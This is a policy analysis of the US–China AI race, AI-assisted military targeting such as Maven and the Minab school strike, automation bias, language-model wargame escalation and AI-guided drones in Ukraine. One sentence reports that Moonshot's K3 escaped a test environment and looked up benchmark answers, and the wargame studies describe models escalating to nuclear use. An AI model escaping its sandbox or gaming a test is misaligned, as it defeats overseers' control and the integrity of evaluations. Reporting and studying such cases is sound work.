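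Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison using its own index, which combines many tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for hacking ability alone. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with secret questions.

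| What the tests measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, secret questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

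The gap between the last two rows suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model.

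It is hard to say whether China is catching up. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release, so Moonshot's 64-day lag looks like progress. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In November 2025, Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency) put the American lead at six to nine months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up in 2025, but on these measures they have not.

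Another popular figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the gap there between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. These percentages cannot be converted into months, and voters may not notice differences that matter on long, difficult tasks.

### Years behind in computing power

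The gap in computing power is far larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chip designer Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their method for Epoch AI had several steps:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite photographs.
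2. From those they estimated how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could draw.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as moving fans and water vapour, and concluded that three of the four suitable buildings were running.
4. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use.
5. They converted the total into the equivalent number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit.

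Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of Colossus 2 in the United States. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the highest figure would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger today, but this hardly changes the comparison.

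National totals are more useful than a comparison of two buildings. The United States has roughly seven times China's computing power according to Wang, and nine times according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. China is further behind in chip production. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. One of Huawei's main constraints is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

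China has more computing power than its own chip production provides because it also uses foreign chips. Chinese companies have bought them, smuggled them and rented them in other countries' data centres. The rented share alone is equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post. That is twelve times Horinger's computing power. Renting helps Chinese companies train models in peacetime, but in a war the chips' owners could cut off access within hours.

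### Fielded systems and combat

Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI systems that Chinese units use. In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft, undersea drones and armed robots through Beijing, but a parade doesn't show how well the machines work or how many soldiers can use them. American intelligence agencies were more definite about satellites, stating in their 2025 threat assessment that China has weapons "intended to target U.S. and allied satellites" (quoted by Probasco and colleagues).

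The difference in combat experience is easier to establish. The Atlantic Council (2026) records confirmed uses of AI in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Pakistan flew Chinese fighters against India in May 2025, which tested the aircraft and missiles but gave little evidence of how Chinese commanders would perform.

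American forces have therefore learned things about AI from combat that the PLA can only try to learn from simulations. But neither Venezuela nor Iran could do much to blind American satellites or jam American networks, so American officers may also have learned to trust software that has never faced a serious attack.

### Which gaps matter in a war

A three-month lag in general AI ability probably matters least. Armed forces take years to change how they work, and software that recognises ships in photographs does not need the newest language model. By the time officers have learned to use a system, the country that is behind will usually have a model as good as the one inside it.

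Hacking is the main exception, because the first side to find a flaw can exploit it before the other side knows it exists. A lag of six or seven months could be a serious disadvantage in hacking, but a model that lags can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Barry found to be the best open-weight model at hacking. Researchers gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

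Computing power would matter more in a long war than in a short one. Parrack argues that as AI improves, more chips will mean more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. If that is right, a ninefold advantage in computing power amounts to a very large reserve of labour. In the first weeks of a fight over Taiwan, though, commanders would depend on the missiles, drones, sensors and trained crews they already had, and much of the software would run on small chips inside the weapons. If China's submarine-hunting projects work, they could matter more in those weeks than the size of Colossus 2.

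### How a lead leaks

A rival can acquire AI knowledge without doing all the work itself, and the simplest way is to read what others publish. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Chinese engineers could use it as easily as American ones.

Downloading released weights also costs little. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's top research academy, had built a military chatbot from an early version of Llama, a model released by the American company Meta. American companies that want a downloadable model may now do best with a Chinese one. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026, about three months further back than China's Kimi.

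Espionage can give China information that companies keep secret. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Court cases reveal only the spies who were caught, so nobody can estimate how much of the gap espionage has closed.

Distillation is the method that worries Washington most. It means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, so it works even on closed models. Elbaum gives the example of Stanford researchers who in 2023 spent $600 on a model that followed instructions about as well as one that had cost $82,000 to train. The Stanford team started with Meta's finished Llama model, so the $600 covered only the last step and the comparison understates the cost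 of distillation.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using Nvidia chips that American law bars it from having, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic had previously complained about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Forkast reported. The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than would be expected from its general scores. That would make sense if American models refuse to answer many hacking questions, because Moonshot could not have trained Kimi K3 on answers those models never gave.

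If so, the protection did not last. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, and its successor solved 81% about three months later. By then, a British government institute had estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Chipmaking capacity spreads more slowly than software, because a factory cannot be copied by downloading it. China can get around this by smuggling chips or renting computing power, but only while the owner of the chips fails to notice or chooses not to stop it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary from late November, describes simultaneous American moves that month against smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months. It is too early to see this effect in the scores.

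### Protect the lead, or stop relying on it

One response is for the United States to spend more and stop its technology from reaching China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. The company competes with the Chinese developers that these measures would hurt, so it has a commercial reason to recommend them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar conclusion about chips. It calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

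Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon staff inside AI companies. When they saw an important new capability coming, the Pentagon would get exclusive use of the model before the public did. If rivals can start copying a model only once it is public, and need three months to do it, three months of exclusive use would double the military lead to six months. However, a spy could undo this gain, and the companies would lose three months of sales. The Pentagon would also be using each model when people knew least about its faults, so Elbaum wants automated safety checks.

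The opposite response is to doubt that a lead in models can last long enough to matter. Despite American chip controls and hundreds of billions of dollars of private spending, Chinese models are a few months behind. Perhaps they would have caught up without the controls. But if China matches every American advance within half a year, rushing each one gives the United States a few months of advantage that most military units are too slow to use.

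Parrack concludes from this that the United States could safely slow the development of frontier models because its real advantage is its chips. The paper considers several ways this could go wrong: China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, export controls might fail during the slowdown, or the United States might accidentally lose its lead. The failure of export controls is the most serious risk, because the argument relies on the chip advantage lasting. So someone who wants to slow down has good reason to support export controls, which people usually associate with racing.

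### What Beijing says it wants

China presents itself as supporting limits on military AI. In a paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021, its diplomats urged all countries, especially major powers, to use military AI cautiously and not to seek absolute military advantage. They also wanted humans to keep control of weapons and remain responsible for them. In 2018, China had said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

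China later proposed a definition that greatly narrows that offer. In 2022 it suggested prohibiting weapons that are lethal, operate without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn to do things their makers did not expect. The ban would cover only weapons that meet all five conditions. Few generals would want such a weapon, and any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban.

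Beijing blames Washington for the rivalry. Its 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of provoking competition among the major powers and undermining strategic stability, and Chinese officials describe the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The PLA's purchases partly fit this account, since many are meant for finding American submarines and countering American satellites. But China would need the same tools to invade Taiwan, so the purchases do not show whether it is acting out of fear or ambition.

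China's statements about space call for caution. It says it opposes an arms race there, but it has shown that it can destroy satellites, and the PLA is seeking to buy software to track them. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that China also proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws. The draft cites possible attacks on critical infrastructure and the defence industry. The export controls would limit foreign access to such tools but would not stop the PLA from using them.

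The two countries also give each other reasons to hurry. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond to China's fast prototyping by reforming how it buys weapons and experimenting more quickly. A Chinese analyst who read Hegseth's strategy could easily recommend the same to Beijing.

### Moonshot's decision to hold back

A week after that draft appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

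*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's loss of hacking skill. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts to get its own code to run on the target. A version with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, so it failed twice as often. DeepSeek's rival model scored 85.7% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot therefore gave up first place among these Chinese models in a skill that some customers want.

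Moonshot's restraint is a clear counterexample to the claim that rivals never hold back, though the company gave up little. The model stayed within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test and was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful, since the White House was accusing it of using banned chips and Beijing was drafting rules on this kind of tool. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

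The decision may mean very little for the PLA. Moonshot limited what outsiders, including Americans who might use the model against China, can download, but it had already trained the stronger version to make the comparison. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so Moonshot could hardly refuse if the armed forces asked for the 90.5% model. A unit delaying a useful system because it had failed its tests would be better evidence of Chinese military restraint, but if that has happened, the PLA has not published it.

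## AI in targeting: from Project Maven to the 2026 war with Iran

Much of what American forces have learned about AI in combat comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. In 2026 the programme's main product, the Maven Smart System, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, and one missile that day hit a primary school.

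### How Maven works

Before Maven, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the problem with a 2022 statement by the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The data was also scattered. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said staff had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

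Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor. By May 2025 the Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that it now has about 80,000.

Maven is a decision-support system. A strike planned with it goes through roughly these steps:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and listening equipment collect data. In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into the system.
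2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. The software shows the target on a map with friendly forces, civilians and other intelligence. A language model can answer questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do.
5. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
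6. A person chooses one and orders the strike.
7. A crew or a missile carries it out, and analysts watch the result on the same screen.

AI does most of steps 2, 4 and 5, and people make the decisions in steps 3 and 6. But a target can also come from an intelligence database that analysts compiled years earlier, and it's possible that nobody has looked at a new picture of it.

The language model in step 4 has been Anthropic's Claude, although a dispute over limits on its use has put its future there in doubt. Palantir and Anthropic agreed to bring it to classified networks in November 2024, so it had been available for little more than a year when the war began. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets in Iran and supplied their coordinates. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself,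 according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Both accounts can be true, because a person who approves items on a ranked list makes the final decision, but the software strongly influences which targets that person considers.

### Measured gains

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people could match the performance of the unit that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. The comparison may overstate Maven's benefit, because nobody was attacking the corps or its networks during the exercises, but the reduction in staff would still be large even if the hundredfold figure were greatly exaggerated.

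*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats figures from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad conditions, Maven's score fell below 30%. The software has improved a great deal since then. CSIS says it can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this.

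*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that CENTCOM used Claude and Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The paper also cites a claim in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that the programme has raised the possible pace to 5,000 targets a day. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a CSIS estimate of the pace after three weeks.

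| Campaign or capacity | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Iraq, start of the 2003 invasion (implied by Kane and Chaudhry) | Somewhat under 500 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | About 1,000 |
| Iran, after three weeks | 300–500 |
| Iran, average over 38 days | About 340 |
| Maven's claimed capacity | 5,000 |

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That would mean the old limit was about 100 targets a day, which is hard to reconcile with the pace in 2003. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a gain per staff member, since the United States could already find several hundred targets a day with a staff of 2,000.

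The table also suggests that targeting did not limit the campaign for most of its length. The pace fell by more than half after the first day, though the software presumably did not get slower. Planners may have had fewer fixed targets left, or fewer aircraft and missiles ready. Munitions may also explain part of the improvement over 2003, because an aircraft with several guided weapons can hit several targets in one flight. Isolating AI's share would require comparing similar forces with and without Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed in the war.

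So AI probably made the first day's pace possible with a much smaller staff, and contributed less to the total of 13,000. Against a stronger enemy, the smaller staff could matter more than the speed, because an enemy with good missiles could find and destroy a headquarters of 2,000 people more easily than a team of 20 that can work from almost anywhere.

### What the strikes achieved

Al-Monitor quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who argued that a system that cuts the time a strike takes from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran had not become obsolete by September 2026. According to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026), its government was still in power and had announced at least 58 executions since the start of the year. President Trump was still trying to pressure it and had repeatedly threatened to bomb civilian infrastructure.

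The White House said in April that American forces had hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is decent evidence of success if the campaign was meant to damage Iran's armed forces, but very little evidence if it was meant to replace the government or force it to give in. Maven helps officers choose what to hit and how to hit it, but someone still has to work out what destroying a target will accomplish.

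The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 without anything like Maven, but it had a large ground army and a goal that force could achieve. The Iran campaign is therefore good evidence for the first premise of the case for investing, that AI gives a real military advantage, as long as "advantage" means finding and striking targets more efficiently. It is much weaker evidence that the United States would have suffered from being a few years behind in this technology, because American aircraft would have outclassed Iran's defences either way and a larger staff could have drawn up the target lists.

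### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators put the number of children killed at more than 120. Iran has said at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

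The Trump administration at first blamed Iran. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "mistakes are made". In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

People familiar with the military's inquiry have described a chain of failures that began years before the war:

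- In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them. The note went unseen, and the military's systems were not connected to one another, as The Decoder reported from a Los Angeles Times investigation.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the place as a military site. One source told reporters that the building was down as a factory and was an approved target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
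- CENTCOM officers took the coordinates from that outdated data, according to a preliminary finding that Futurism repeats from The New York Times.
- Officers are supposed to check old entries against newer satellite images. They apparently did not do so sufficiently, which Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, says reports attribute to the fast pace of the war's first phase.

The information was not hard to find. Public sources showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

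AI's role is much less clear. Futurism reported that military investigators examined whether an AI model or other data-processing software was to blame, while officials said the cause was ultimately human error. The former officials who spoke to Semafor also blamed people and outdated data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times much the same, but he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

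The UN mission found in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target. It judged the strike an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, and said American forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Those findings concern the duty to verify targets, which applies whatever software an army uses. The American officer who led the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version of the report in April, but CENTCOM kept it, Egypt Independent reported. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

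None of these accounts establishes or rules out that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Critics who say that AI bombed a school claim more than they can know. Officials who blame people rather than AI may be right, but the Pentagon has a reason to prefer that answer, since nine days after the strike it ordered that Maven become a permanent programme. The two explanations can also overlap, because a person can enter the wrong label in a database and software can then pass it to a commander before anyone checks it.

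Even if the pace of the first day is why nobody caught the mistake, that alone would not make AI responsible, because commanders could order fast opening attacks before AI. But attacking more targets leads to more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. A force that is wrong about one target in 1,000 would make one mistake on the first day in Iran and 13 over the campaign.

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. The military also strengthened its procedures for refreshing old targets. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven still cannot correct the databases, so a wrong entry may remain after someone spots it.

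These repairs are sensible and show that AI can make targeting safer as well as faster. Comparing old and new pictures of thousands of buildings is dull work that suits a machine. Staff could also have done much of it before the war without delaying any strikes, especially for buildings that had been on a list for years. Amnesty International USA points out that in 2025 the Pentagon instead cut its programmes for reducing civilian harm. In this case, the lack of earlier safety work seems to have done more harm than a few extra minutes of review would have.

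### How long a person looks at each target

CSIS praises Maven for reducing the number of staff needed but does not say how long anyone spends checking a target. To see why that matters, suppose 1,000 targets need approval in a day and each staff member works twelve hours.

| | 2,000 staff without Maven | 20 staff with Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per target | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| Share spent on analysis | 3% | 100% |
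| Analysis per target | 43 minutes | 14 minutes |

The 3% is Cukor's figure, and the 100% assumes that Maven does all the data gathering. Even then, people have only a third as long to think about each target. These figures illustrate how part of the saving in staff comes from giving each target less human attention. They are not estimates of what happened in the war with Iran, since CENTCOM surely had more than 20 people working on it. An army could keep most of the saving and still review targets more carefully. With 60 people instead of 20, each target would again get 43 minutes, and the staff would still be 97% smaller than in 2003.

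In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software used in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, a person formally approved every strike but had too little time to find most of the errors.

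### Automation bias

People often defer to a machine's advice even when they have good reason to doubt it, a habit known as automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to warn them, they missed problems that people without it noticed. When it gave wrong advice, many followed it, even though their fully reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

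Michael Horowitz, who also studied how armies adopt new technology, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Their 2024 paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, the "very basic" AI training that the Pentagon was preparing in December 2026 could make some of them too trusting. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and trained officers may behave differently.

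Language models may make the problem worse. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with exact coordinates will encourage officers to defer to them. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but these percentages are a poor guide to targeting errors because those models are now old and Maven supplies its model with intelligence data. Their worry doesn't depend on the percentages. A model that is wrong less often may be harder to supervise, since a reviewer who has approved 500 good suggestions will probably look less carefully at the next one.

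Tech Brew quotes experts who say that human review of targets in Iran became a rubber stamp. That is possible, but the article gives no figures for how often reviewers rejected a target. The rejection rate would be one of the most useful numbers the Pentagon could publish, especially if it tested reviewers by including targets it knew were wrong.

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine suggests that reviewers need to understand the system's limits and have other evidence to check it against. In September 1983, a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov later said he had thought the chances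 of a real attack were about even.

Petrov had a few minutes, a reason to doubt the machine and a second source of information. Someone who reviewed the Minab target using only the old database would have lacked the last two. According to Semafor, without newer pictures to compare, reviewers had little reason to question the label. A human reviewer therefore adds little safety unless that person can spot errors in the software or the database. Giving each reviewer a recent photograph might help more than giving them another ten minutes.

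### Language models in simulated crises

A commander who can use a language model to choose targets can also ask it whether to strike at all. To study what models might advise, researchers have had them play national leaders in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, reported the first widely cited experiment on these risks. In each run, one model played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models with three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

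All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against each other. Some did so even when the game began in peace. Nuclear strikes were rare, except with a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to make a model helpful and safe. This is some evidence that such training works but does not remove the tendency to escalate.

These models are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026): GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted what the rival would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

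At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. The models could make concessions, from small ones up to surrender, but never did, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

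The last result is the most relevant to the speed of military decisions. If time pressure makes a model's advice more aggressive, an army that uses AI to decide faster could get worse advice and have less time to check it. However, the result comes from a few games with one model, and newer models may behave differently.

The 95% figure comes from games and does not measure how likely a model is to advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models were playing through a nuclear crisis, with a rival to beat and nuclear weapons on the list of moves. They may have treated it as fiction, and much of the fiction they were trained on ends in war. They also played leaders rather than advisers, whose advice can be rejected. The games did not include a cabinet, allies or a frightened public, all of which make real leaders more careful. Small changes to the instructions might also produce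 quite different play.

Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found broad agreement between the two, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied from one model to another. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Real teams of such people would presumably disagree a lot, so the models are a poor substitute for human players.

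None of these experiments measured what a commander does with the advice. The danger depends on how often a model wrongly recommends escalation and how often an officer follows a bad recommendation. The crisis games give a rough idea of the first rate under artificial conditions, and research on automation bias suggests that the second is well above zero. Researchers could measure both together by presenting experienced officers with the same crisis, giving half of them a model's advice, and comparing their decisions. They could also vary the time limit to see how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from time pressure.

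## Drones in Ukraine and the American effort to match them

American forces in Iran used AI against an enemy that could do little to disrupt it. In Ukraine, both armies jam, copy and counter each other's drones, and if one side falls behind, its drones soon stop reaching their targets. The war in Ukraine is therefore the clearest case of how falling behind in fielded weapons harms an army during fighting. It also helped persuade the Pentagon to request about 240 times as much money for one small drone office as the office had received the year before.

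### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

Most Ukrainian drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the commands travel by radio, so a jammer can block them with noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers and often flying too low for a good signal. Jamming has made thousands of drones crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

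Ukrainian engineers responded with terminal guidance, software that can fly the last stretch without the pilot:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio, as before.
2. While the link still works, the pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. A small computer on the drone finds the target again in each new camera image.
4. The software steers towards it until the drone hits, whether or not the radio still works.

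CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that companies sell the software in modules that fit many types of drone. One module, the TFL-1, costs about $50, and more than 30 Ukrainian formations were using it by early 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said the strike would have been impossible without the software.

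A person still picks the target, so a drone like this is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if what looked like a tank was something else.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

In the summer of 2024 a Ukrainian official said the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who served with an FPV drone team the following winter, counted hits on 43% of its flights. Including missions the team had turned down because of jamming, weather or technical faults lowered the rate to 20–30%.

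Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The TFL-1 reportedly makes strikes up to four times as successful. A fourfold gain is possible only where pilots hit less than a quarter of their targets without help, so it must apply to heavily jammed areas or inexperienced pilots, not to the typical flight of 2024.

If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, an army needs 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7. A side without the software would have to build and fly five times as many drones to do the same damage. The average gain is probably smaller. These figures do not come from controlled trials, and crews may well use guided and unguided drones against different targets.

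Some soldiers were unimpressed by AI targeting. One told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested it and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that such drones still needed an operator to identify targets and could not adapt to new conditions on their own. The military news site Trench Art later reported that guidance had largely solved the jamming problem. All three accounts may have been accurate at the time, because the software improved and spread quickly.

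### How long an advantage lasts

Russian engineers got around jamming more simply, by putting a spool of fibre-optic cable on the drone. The cable unwinds in flight and carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. It adds weight and can snag, but Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair a Ukrainian committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that the cable had turned out far more effective than AI. He said Russia had produced such drones on a large scale while Ukrainian companies concentrated on targeting software. In this case the more effective weapon also left the pilot in control until the end, still able to stop the attack.

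Judging by the dates, jamming kept its advantage over short-range drones for perhaps six to eighteen months. It had cut hit rates by the summer of 2024. According to Trench Art, AI guidance became common on short-range drones from 2025 and on longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) similarly reports that the war has shortened development cycles from years to months. Both sides have used this technology. By the end of 2023, Russia's Lancet attack drones carried small Nvidia computers to recognise targets.

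A lag of a few months therefore matters far more in drone warfare than in frontier models, because an army that is slow to counter jamming can lose thousands of drones and expose the soldiers who depend on them.

### Which investments paid

Higher production made a large difference. Ukraine built about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and nearly 5 million in 2025, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*. Gains in production and accuracy multiply, so three times as many drones, each twice as likely to hit, do six times the damage. Ukraine and Russia both rely on Chinese parts to build their drones. China stopped sending drone components to Ukraine in 2024, which forced Ukrainian companies to find other suppliers. It supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

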